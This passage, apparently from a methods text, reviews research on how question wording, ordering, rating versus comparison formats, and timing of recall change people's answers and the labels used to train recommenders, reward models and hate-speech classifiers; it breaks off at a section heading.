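An experiment described by Schwarz suggests how much people may add when they have to consider each item. People who answered one general question reported an average of 20.5 restaurant dinners in three months, while those who answered separate questions about Chinese, Greek, Italian, American, Mexican and fast-food restaurants reported 26.0. Participants gave counts rather than ticking boxes, and the researchers had no record of the true number. Separate yes/no questions would probably also produce more yeses than a list of boxes to tick, though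 some of the extra ones could come from people who tend to agree with anything. Separate questions also have to cover everything relevant, because people tend to forget restaurants of a kind not mentioned, even when there is a final question about any others. Researchers have also varied the layout of options for object labels, including in an experiment on hate speech.

### People who use the same scale differently

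Some people choose the ends of almost any scale, and others stay near the middle. The clearest measurements of this difference come from labels for objects, because several people can rate the same object. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Because raters use the scale differently, a painting's average rating reflects their habits as well as its quality.

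The same experts also compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings and choices into rankings and measured how well the experts agreed, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for choices, and it was still higher for choices when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements. An expert who tends to give high scores would give them to both paintings in a pair, so the habit doesn't affect the choice. Comparisons can also separate paintings that would get the same score, as many do when an expert has only five scores for fifty paintings.

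But a ranking does not show whether even the best painting is good. Zhao and colleagues used the choices to order the paintings and the ratings that experts agreed on to place them on a 1-to-5 scale. Stress researchers would face the same limitation if they asked students only whether they felt more stressed than yesterday. A habit of choosing high numbers would no longer affect the answers, but the researchers couldn't distinguish a student who is always stressed from one who never is. Subtracting each student's average from their ratings has the same drawback.

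### When ratings and choices contradict each other

People's ratings and choices can contradict each other systematically, which random error around fixed preferences would not explain. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), people chose between two bets and later put a price on each. One bet offered a better chance of winning, and the other a bigger prize. For example, a 90% chance of $4 and a 10% chance of $36 are both worth $3.60 on average. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

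Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, usually by too little. People who choose between bets have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by the same researchers, found the reversals again among patrons playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, so neither inexperience nor a lack of stakes can fully explain them. A model trained on the prices would learn that these people prefer large prizes, while one trained on their choices would learn that they prefer good odds.

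Developers can ask people to score AI answers one at a time or to compare them. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for 500 pairs of answers. Some workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers inferred a preference for whichever answer in a pair scored higher. Other workers saw both answers and chose one or called them equal. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs.

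Most of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons involved ties. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were equal but the workers who compared the answers preferred one. In 17.5%, the ratings differed but the workers who compared the answers judged them equal. The ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of pairs.

Different workers used each format, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's choice matched the majority of three others using the same format, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time by the same rule. The format may still have had an effect, because combining three people's judgements should remove some random error, but the 59.4% figure greatly overstates it.

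In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same people rated two answers from an AI system and then compared them. The two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference, although people may have wanted their choice to match the ratings they had just given. The comparisons still added information, because people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

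### What changed in the trained models

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using judgements from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers written by a small language model, and people judged the winners against answers from a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the reward model trained on choices raised it by 4.3 points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.0. The format used for testing therefore affected which training format looked better.

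Wang and colleagues found little difference between reward models trained on human ratings and those trained on human preferences. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences scored 93.7, which suggests that each format contained some information that the other lacked.

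### Showing people a prediction

Film recommenders learn from users' ratings, and the rating screen may also show a predicted rating. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) found that users rated fairly consistently across different rating scales but moved their ratings towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Users could, however, detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

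Showing users a predicted rating before they enter their own makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that a user would otherwise have given three, and the user sees the prediction and enters three and a half. The measured error falls from one star to half a star. When the developers retrain the system on that rating, they build part of the original error into it.

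### Reducing a graded preference to a yes or no

Developers often ask how strongly people prefer one answer and then discard that information. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference scales with five or eight points that developers reduce to a binary signal for training. Asking only for a binary judgement has an advantage, since simple formats take raters less mental effort, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues. But once people have given a graded answer, merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out.

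Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 95% prefer C to D. Most reward models use the same formula as the delivery game, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. The correct difference is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.4, for the first pair and ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, for the second. A developer could estimate both from a hundred binary labels per pair. With one binary label per pair, the data will usually show only that A beat B and C beat D. If a rater instead answers "slightly better" for the first pair and "much better" for the second, those single labels also give some information about the size of each difference.

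Slight preferences also seem less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two AI answers they would rather receive, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

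In HelpSteer2-Preference, the model that scored 92.7 was trained with "much better" preferences weighted three times as heavily as "slightly better" ones. A model trained without preference strength scored 91.5. Another model, trained to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the preference was stronger, also scored 91.5, so the benefit of preference strength depends on how developers use it.

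Both methods require someone to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns this from the data. The model subtracts one answer's score from the other's and learns thresholds that divide the differences into ranges, one for each option on the preference scale. If the thresholds were 0.5 and 2, a difference of 1 would correspond to "slightly better" and a difference of 3 to a stronger preference.

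This model made 282 errors on RewardBench when trained on the graded labels, compared with 433 for a model trained on binary versions of the same labels. It was also wrong by much smaller margins, but the margins are hard to compare because each model scores on its own scale. The new method's advantage over other methods that use preference strength was less consistent. Its best version had the highest average in seven of twelve comparisons.

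Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of a shift in how people use the scale by moving between a quarter and all of the labels by one level. The average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The thresholds had adapted to the shift. But the model learns one set of thresholds for everyone, so it can't adjust separately for a rater who says "much better" about almost everything and one who hardly ever does.

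## How the order of questions and options changes the answer

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when the wording and options stay the same. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment that asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The share who said yes was 37% when this question came first and 73% when it came right after a question about whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

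In a 1947 poll, 13% of people would let businesses spend money on election campaigns when that question came first, but 24% would when it followed the same question about labour unions. Support for spending by unions fell from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig explained results like these by a norm of evenhandedness, meaning that people who have granted something to one side feel they should grant it to the other.

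Stark and colleagues repeated the 1947 experiment in 11 samples from ten countries. In seven samples, people favoured one group over the other on the first question, and the expected shift appeared in six of them. In the other four, people viewed unions and businesses the same way, and the order made no difference. This supports the fairness explanation, since people who treat both groups equally have no double standard to correct.

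### Moving towards an earlier answer or away from it

Earlier questions also affect answers when fairness isn't involved. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people form judgments of their own lives when they are asked. Some things, such as a serious illness or a divorce, come to mind almost every time. Others come to mind only because something, such as a previous question, has just brought them up.

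Information that an earlier question brings to mind can move a later answer in either direction, depending on how people use it. If they count it as part of what they are judging, their answer moves towards it, which psychologists call assimilation. If they use it as a standard of comparison, their answer moves away from it, which is called contrast. In a 1985 experiment, Fritz Strack, Schwarz and a colleague asked people to recall three good or three bad events and then rate their satisfaction with life. When the events were recent, people who recalled good ones reported more satisfaction. When the events were at least five years old, people who recalled bad ones reported more, presumably because their present life looked better in comparison.

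In *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack’s (1999) “Reports of Subjective Well-Being”*, a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects to the use of this experiment. He writes that people who are simply asked how their life is going are unlikely to start thinking about events from five years ago. The experiment shows that contrast can happen, but not how often it does in an ordinary questionnaire.

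A developer who puts another question before a stress rating can't easily predict whether the question will raise or lower the rating. After a question about exams, one student may count next week's exam as part of their present stress and give a higher rating. Another may remember last year's exams, decide that today is not so bad by comparison, and give a lower rating.

### Two questions about abortion

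The best-known case of an answer moving away from an earlier one comes from Schuman and Presser. In 1979, they asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and whether a woman should be able to get one if the baby is likely to have a serious defect. When the question about wanting no more children came first, 60.7% said yes to it, compared with 48.1% when it came second. At least one person in eight would therefore have been labelled differently if the order had been reversed. Support for abortion in the case of a birth defect hardly changed (84.0% when asked first and 83.0% when asked second).

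One explanation is contrast. Wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason to someone who has just considered a serious birth defect. Another is that people expect the interviewer not to ask about the same thing twice, so they may take the second question to be about women who want no more children for reasons other than a birth defect. However, when other researchers asked people why they supported or opposed abortion for a woman who wants no more children, nobody mentioned birth defects.

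Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 in 14 samples from 12 countries. Asking about the birth defect first lowered support for abortion in the other case by 10.2 points in one American sample and by 5.5 points in another, although the smaller drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the other countries except Japan, which showed no effect, the drop ranged from 3.4 points in Sweden to 20.8 in one of two German samples.

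Both explanations assume that people consider a birth defect the better reason for an abortion. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, abortion for either reason had about equal support when each question came first, yet the order effect still appeared. Stark and colleagues conclude that this challenges both explanations. Contrast could still explain the effect, though, because a yes/no question shows only whether people find a reason good enough. A Dane could think a birth defect is a far stronger reason than the other one and still say yes to both questions.

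The effect also depends on age. According to Schwarz, the order of the questions changed support by 19.5 percentage points among younger people and made no difference among those aged 65 and over. Laboratory experiments suggest that memory is the reason. Order affected the answers of people aged 20 to 40, and of people aged 60 to 100 who did well on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It did not affect the answers of older people who did badly on the test, probably because they no longer had the first question in mind. Survey researchers weaken the effect in the same way, by putting unrelated questions between two related ones.

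Schwarz warns that the age pattern may not hold for personal or emotional questions. Older people can find it harder to put a thought aside, so an upsetting question might affect their later answers more than younger people's. A health app's question about a recent bereavement might have this effect.

The order of the questions determines whether age predicts the answer. Support falls with age when the question about wanting no more children comes first, but older and younger people give similar answers when it comes second.

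Question order affects comparisons between countries less. Across countries, the share of people who supported abortion for a woman who wants no more children correlated at 0.91 between the two question orders. For the other three questions that Stark and colleagues tested, the correlations were between 0.95 and 0.99.

### Life satisfaction after a question about marriage

Researchers have argued more about order effects in questions on life satisfaction. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz, Strack and a colleague asked people how satisfied they were with their life as a whole and with their marriage or relationship. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when it came second. In an earlier experiment with students, the correlation between life satisfaction and how often they went on dates rose from −0.12 to 0.66 when the dating question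 came first. Schwarz and Strack attribute this to assimilation, in which the first question brings the relationship or the dates to mind and people then count them heavily when they judge their lives.

Two variations support this account. When people answered questions about their job, leisure and marriage before rating their life, the correlation between marital and life satisfaction was only 0.46, since they had more to consider. When an introduction announced two questions about well-being, the correlation fell to 0.18, apparently because people had already reported on their marriage and took "life as a whole" to mean the rest of their life.

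The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain, so relationship satisfaction would explain 0.32² = 10% of the variance in life satisfaction with one order and 0.67² = 45% with the other. A developer who trained a model on answers from the second order would conclude that relationships matter far more to life satisfaction than a developer who used the first.

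Schimmack argues that these experiments are unrepresentative. Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments* checks a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results over others. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results are published, small studies will report larger effects than large studies do.

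To correct for this, Schimmack plotted the size of each effect against its sampling error. For correlations converted to a standard scale, this error is 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of people, so it is about 0.10 for 100 people and 0.01 for 7,000. He fitted a line through the points and extended it to a sampling error of zero to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. The estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = 0.088), while smaller studies very clearly tended to report larger effects (p = 0.0001). Three results from Strack and Schwarz lay far above the line.

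This method has limits. Small studies can also find larger effects because researchers run them under more controlled conditions, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the effect is zero. But a replication of the marriage experiment with 7,460 people supports the same conclusion. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Most participants had done other tasks beforehand, which could have weakened the effect, but among the 470 who answered these questions before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

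*The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* reports similar results from ordinary interviews. People rated their life satisfaction more than once in the same interview, and the topics they discussed in between had only small effects on the final rating.

Schwarz and Strack's chapter contains a partial answer to the criticism. They expect an order effect only when the earlier question brings up something people would not have thought of anyway, so someone who constantly thinks about their marriage should show little effect. Schimmack replies that this makes the original result harder to believe, because most married people would probably think of their marriage without a reminder. He also complains that the chapter presents the two striking experiments first and the limits afterwards.

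Some order effects on life satisfaction may still be large. In one experiment, the correlation between people's rating of their own health and their life satisfaction was 0.31 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.64 when the health question came immediately before it. The correlation was 0.51 when other questions separated the two. The differences were larger among people with chronic illnesses, which is surprising if they think about their health anyway.

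The evidence does not support the claim that life-satisfaction ratings generally change greatly with the previous question, but some questions may still affect the answer to the next one. Developers can avoid much of this risk by asking the general question before the specific ones, though this doesn't remove other passing influences, such as the person's mood.

### First options in writing, last options aloud

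The order of the options also matters, mainly when several of them seem plausible. Most people can think of reasons to make divorce easier to get and reasons to make it harder. People who are satisficing choose the first option they can think of a good reason for.

The option people consider first depends on whether they read the options or hear them. Readers usually start at the top of the list, which makes them more likely to choose an early option (a primacy effect). Listeners have little time to think about the early options because the interviewer keeps reading out new ones. They tend to start with the last option they heard, which makes them more likely to choose a late one (a recency effect).

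In an experiment Schwarz reports, researchers asked people which of four cities was the most attractive, and put Washington, DC, either first or last. When the researchers read the list aloud, more people chose Washington when it came last. The difference was 8 percentage points among people aged 20 to 40 and 24 points among people aged 65 and over. When people read the list themselves, more of them chose Washington when it came first, and the difference was about the same in both age groups.

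Age mattered even more in a telephone survey by Schuman and Presser, who asked whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult, or stay as it is. They read out "more difficult" either second or last. Putting it last raised its share by 36.4 points among people aged 70 and over, but by only 5 points among people under 55, which was not statistically significant. Older people therefore seemed much more conservative about divorce than younger people when "more difficult" came last, but there was no reliable difference between the ages when it came second. Older people probably find it harder to keep several spoken options in mind, which would explain why they have no such trouble with a written list.

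Prompts on a phone screen usually show the options in writing, so people should be more likely to choose the early ones. The prompt in the Dartmouth stress dataset listed "A little stressed" first and the two "Feeling" options last. A student who felt slightly stressed but generally good could have accepted the first option without reading the rest. If a company collected the same labels through both an app and telephone calls, answers would lean towards the first options in the app and towards the last options in the calls, especially among older people.

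### Order effects in labels for tweets

The researchers in the experiments described so far collected self-reports but did not train models on them. The most direct evidence that an instrument can change a trained model comes from object labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how task structure affects the labels people give to tweets (*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, 2022). In their study, 1,007 online workers labelled the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, slides, 2022).

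*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports, as background to a larger experiment, that the share of tweets workers marked as hate speech varied with the format and order of the questions. Workers who chose among three labels on one screen marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. Those who answered separate yes/no questions marked 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first.

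The 7.3-point gap reflects more than question order, because the second question depended on the answer to the first. When offensive language came first, workers saw the hate speech question only if they had called the tweet offensive, so a tweet needed two yeses to count as hate speech, rather than the one it needed when hate speech came first.

Workers could also save time by skipping the second question, which they could do by answering "yes" to hate speech in one version and "no" to offensive language in the other. Both shortcuts would widen the gap. The slides do not show whether workers took them, but Kern and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave false answers to shorten the interview. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a related result from a later experiment, in which workers were less likely to correct a wrong label suggested by a computer if they had to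 enter the right value themselves.

The order of the tweets also affected the labels. Workers marked a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, and 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. This is a contrast effect, like the one that may explain the abortion answers. The researchers present it as preliminary evidence, and it comes from a handful of tweets.

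In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), which Beck's dissertation summarises, the same group found that the more tweets workers had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The decline was statistically significant but small. Workers might get used to unpleasant language, or tire and choose the answer that takes the least thought.

### Models trained on five versions of the same task

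Kern and colleagues trained models on the labels from different versions of a task. They use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect that label collection methods have on the labels and the resulting models. In late 2022, they recruited 917 American workers to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and three workers labelled each tweet in each version.

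In one version, workers saw the hate speech and offensive language labels on a single screen and could tick either, both or neither. In two others, they answered about each label on a separate screen before moving to the next tweet, with hate speech first in one version and offensive language first in the other. In the last two, they labelled all their tweets for one category and then went through the same tweets again for the other. Unlike in the 2022 study, workers who saw separate questions always answered both.

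The researchers then trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the labels from each version. They used 2,250 tweets for training and kept 750 for testing. They trained ten models per version and category and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. The table shows how often workers applied each label and how well the models predicted test labels from all five versions combined. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

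| Version | Hate speech, % of labels | Offensive, % of labels | Model score, hate speech | Model score, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive first | 28.2 | 58.5 | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5 | 54.4 | 0.701 | 0.797 |
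| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Workers labelled 33.5% of tweets as hate speech when they judged all the tweets for hate speech before moving on to the second label, and 26.8% when both labels appeared on one screen. The single screen produced the lowest rates for both labels, perhaps because some workers ticked one box and moved on. Seeing the labels together may also have made workers distinguish too sharply between them. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they regret not testing a single screen with the labels in reverse order.

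Order alone had a smaller effect. When workers labelled tweet by tweet, they called 29.6% of tweets hate speech if that question came first and 28.2% if it came second, a difference of 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the 7.3-point gap in the 2022 study came from skipping questions, though the comparison is rough because the tweets were different. Order made the largest difference in the versions where workers went through the tweets twice. They called 59.0% offensive when that question was asked on the first pass and 54.4% when it was asked on the second, possibly because they were tired by then.

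The models' scores differed by 2.3 points for hate speech and 3.0 for offensive language, less than the labels did. Surprisingly, models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions. If each model had learned a distinct way of labelling from its version, it should have scored higher on that version's labels. The differences between versions may have been too small, compared with ordinary disagreement between workers, for such an advantage to appear.

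The version used to collect test labels often affected accuracy more than the version used to collect training labels. For example, models that predicted offensive language scored worse than average on the single-screen labels, whichever version they were trained on. Two developers with equally good models could therefore report different accuracy only because they collected their test labels differently. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several versions, partly to avoid this.

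Models with similar scores can still disagree about individual tweets. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, agreement between models trained on different versions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, while agreement between the majority labels was only 0.48 to 0.60. Majorities of only three workers would often differ even if everyone used the same version, and a model trained on thousands of labels averages out some of this random error.

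Kern and colleagues point out that differences between versions of the task are error if each tweet has a true label, but if every version is equally valid, developers change what the model is predicting each time they change the task. The second reading is often more plausible for opinions and feelings that people put into words on the spot.

The small differences between these models may not carry over to models trained on self-reports. Order changed the rates in this experiment by at most 4.6 points, but it changed answers to the abortion question by 10 to 20 points in many countries.

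## How the time of asking changes the answer

Suppose a student sits a stressful exam on Tuesday. A researcher can ask about it that evening or a month later, and can ask about the exam alone or the whole week. The student may be in a good or bad mood when asked, and may be answering such a question for the first time or the fiftieth. Studies often vary several of these conditions at once. For example, a questionnaire about the past month involves more delay than a phone prompt, covers a longer period and is usually given only once.

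Researchers who don't want to rely on memory use experience sampling, which means asking people about their current state several times a day, as EmoPhone did with phone prompts. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, in which people fill in a questionnaire about their feelings at the end of each day.

### What people forget and fill in

People tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so someone may report that a panic attack from six weeks ago happened "in the past month". A developer who pairs that answer with that month's heart-rate data will train a model to find signs of an attack in a month that had none.

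People also forget, and they fill the gaps with what they believe about themselves. In a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Michael Ross, students rated their study skills and then either took a course to improve them or joined a waiting list. Those who took the course later remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not raise their grades, but they expected it to have helped, and remembering their earlier skills as worse fitted that belief. If a meditation app asks its users after a month how stressed they used to be, they may likewise remember more stress than they had, making their improvement look larger than it was.

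### The worst moment and the last one

People also judge an experience by some of its moments more than others. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, even though it involved more pain.

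The students' choice depended on whether the pain had eased. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Misjudging the trial's length does not explain most of these choices. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with which one they chose.

Kahneman and his colleagues propose that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last one, and largely neglect its duration. This is now called the peak-end rule. They illustrate it with an earlier study in which people read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. One series ran 2, 5, 8 and another ran 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five minutes of discomfort, so the total rises from 15 to 19, but the average of peak and end falls from (8 +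 8) / 2 = 8 to (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. Readers judged the longer series much less unpleasant, as the rule predicts.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the other patients did (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10). Afterwards they rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4 on a 10-centimetre line, compared with 4.9 for the others.

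The same trial suggests that the peak-end rule is incomplete. Patients' remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with their worst pain, 0.33 with their pain at the end and only 0.10 with the procedure's duration. The correlation with average pain may be highest partly because averaging many ratings reduces the random error found in a single rating.

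Other studies support the effect of the peak more consistently than the effect of the end. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect that was stronger than the effect of duration. But in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a trial with an exercise test, peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variance in how breathless 47 people remembered being, and adding the final rating did not increase that percentage.

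The rule also seems to apply mainly to short, intense episodes that people recall soon afterwards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the influence of the peak and end weakened between three and seven weeks after the event, when people relied more on general knowledge about it. When people judged a whole day, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each had lasted, best predicted their judgment, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

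### Recalled and momentary ratings from the same people

Researchers can measure the effect of recall by asking the same people during a period and again after it. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention*, a review of phone-based research on depression, describes a study in which people remembered their good and bad moods as stronger than they had reported at the time. People without depression exaggerated their good moods more than their bad ones, but depressed patients did not. A model trained on recalled mood could therefore learn a larger difference in good mood between the two groups than one trained on momentary ratings.

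Weekly pain ratings can differ little from daily ones. In a trial with prostate cancer patients, *Comparison of weekly and daily recall of pain as an endpoint* found that weekly ratings were consistently higher than the average of the daily ratings and lower than the highest daily rating. The differences were trivial to small, and the weekly and daily ratings mostly correlated strongly. The daily ratings also relied on some memory, so this comparison probably understates how much weekly ratings differ from ratings made on the spot.

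The length of the period people are asked about can change how they summarise it. In *Comparing recalled versus experienced symptoms of breathlessness ratings*, people's ratings of a single day most closely followed their average breathlessness that day, but their ratings of a week most closely followed the worst moment. Suppose someone's breathlessness is 2 on six days and 9 on the seventh. The weekly average is 3, but the person may well report something closer to 9. A model given only weekly averages of sensor data would lack the information that best predicts the weekly rating.

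People whose health fluctuates can have trouble answering even a question about "today". *Challenges in Using Recommended Quality of Life Measures to Assess Fluctuating Health* points out that when someone's health changes within the period a question covers, nobody can tell from the answer whether they averaged the good and bad parts or reported only one of them. The gap between recalled and momentary ratings may also depend on what people rate. In *Real-time and recollected ratings of pain, mood, and fatigue in older adults*, Ho, Warren and colleagues (2025) found that the gap for pain was related to how much a person's pain varied, but they found no such relationship for mood or fatigue.

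Remembered ratings are sometimes better labels than momentary ones. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences returned for another colonoscopy within about five years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. A developer trying to predict which patients will avoid a repeat examination would therefore do better to ask what they remember, though detecting pain as it happens still requires ratings made during the procedure.

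### The mood of the moment

A person's mood when they are asked a question might influence their answer about a much longer period. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people were more satisfied with their lives as a whole when interviewers phoned on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as evidence of how their life is going, unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause.

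Larger studies have not found effects of this size. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans surveyed over five years. Most kinds of weather made no difference, and the few effects were tiny. This doesn't rule out an effect on unusual days, such as the first warm day after a long winter, but a developer collecting labels all year round can probably ignore the weather. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies that tested more directly whether mood changes judgements of life satisfaction, and found much weaker effects than the original research.

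*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* calls it plausible that mood mainly affects reports about things that are themselves pleasant or unpleasant, such as whether work is interesting or boring. If so, a bad mood should affect an employee's rating of job satisfaction more than their count of the meetings they attended.

If a prompt asks how someone feels now, the developer wants to measure their current mood. The developer still has to spread the prompts over the day, because a model trained only on answers given at 9 p.m. may not work at 9 a.m.

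### The first answer and the fiftieth

When researchers repeatedly ask people about anxiety or symptoms, the levels they report often fall after the first time. People may exaggerate at first, under-report later or really feel better. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, investigated this by randomly varying when people started. In their first experiment, law graduates and their partners kept a diary around the time of the graduates' bar exam. Most couples began five weeks before the exam, and others two weeks before, the day before or a week after.

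On the same day, the newcomers usually reported more anxiety than people who had been answering for weeks. Shrout and colleagues measured the gap in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among graduates who began a week after the exam, the gap was 0.84 for morning anxiety and 0.88 for physical symptoms, even though many of them were on holiday. The day before the exam, graduate newcomers reported more physical symptoms but not more anxiety.

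Shrout and colleagues conclude that the first answers are too high, rather than the later ones too low. Apart from the first answers, people's reported anxiety rose before the exam and dropped after it, as expected. In a second experiment, college students started on seven different days, and their first report tended to be higher than the next ones whatever the starting day. These results are suggestive, but without an independent measure of anxiety, they can't rule out that people began under-reporting on the second day.

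The effect could distort a before-and-after comparison. In the student experiment, morning anxiety fell by 1.00 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculate that if the earlier rating had been the students' first, the drop would have appeared to be 1.56 standard deviations. For physical symptoms, the apparent drop would have been nearly three times too large.

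Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, found the effect again in three online experiments with 5,285 people. In one experiment, a random half of the participants answered on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the rest only on Wednesday. On Wednesday, first-time respondents rated their anxiety at 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who had also answered on Tuesday rated theirs at 2.02, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations. Vigour showed almost no gap (0.04). Slightly more people dropped out of the group asked to answer twice, but the result held even when the researchers assumed that the extra dropouts had been extremely anxious.

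Studies that use phone prompts have often found a smaller effect or none. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combined seven such studies and found average gaps between −0.05 and 0.14. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no effect, and neither did a German diary experiment with more than 1,200 women that Anvari and colleagues cite. The effect is real in some settings, but a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

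An inflated first answer matters little among the roughly 200 that a typical EmoPhone student gave in the later waves. It matters more when a developer collects only one questionnaire per person, because every label is then a first answer.

Repetition can also change how people answer. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows that 706 American adults answered prompts 32% faster by the end of a week, and that most of the speed-up came in the first nine prompts. Practice could explain this, but some people may also stop paying attention. In another study the paper cites, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. The paper also describes research in which people who had answered many questions about anxiety set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious.

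EmoPhone tests on each student's latest answers but sets the boundary between HIGH and LOW from the earlier ones, so a gradual change of this kind would affect the test. If students became more reluctant over time to call themselves stressed, more of their test answers would fall below the boundary, even if their stress had stayed the same.

### Whether asking changes the feeling

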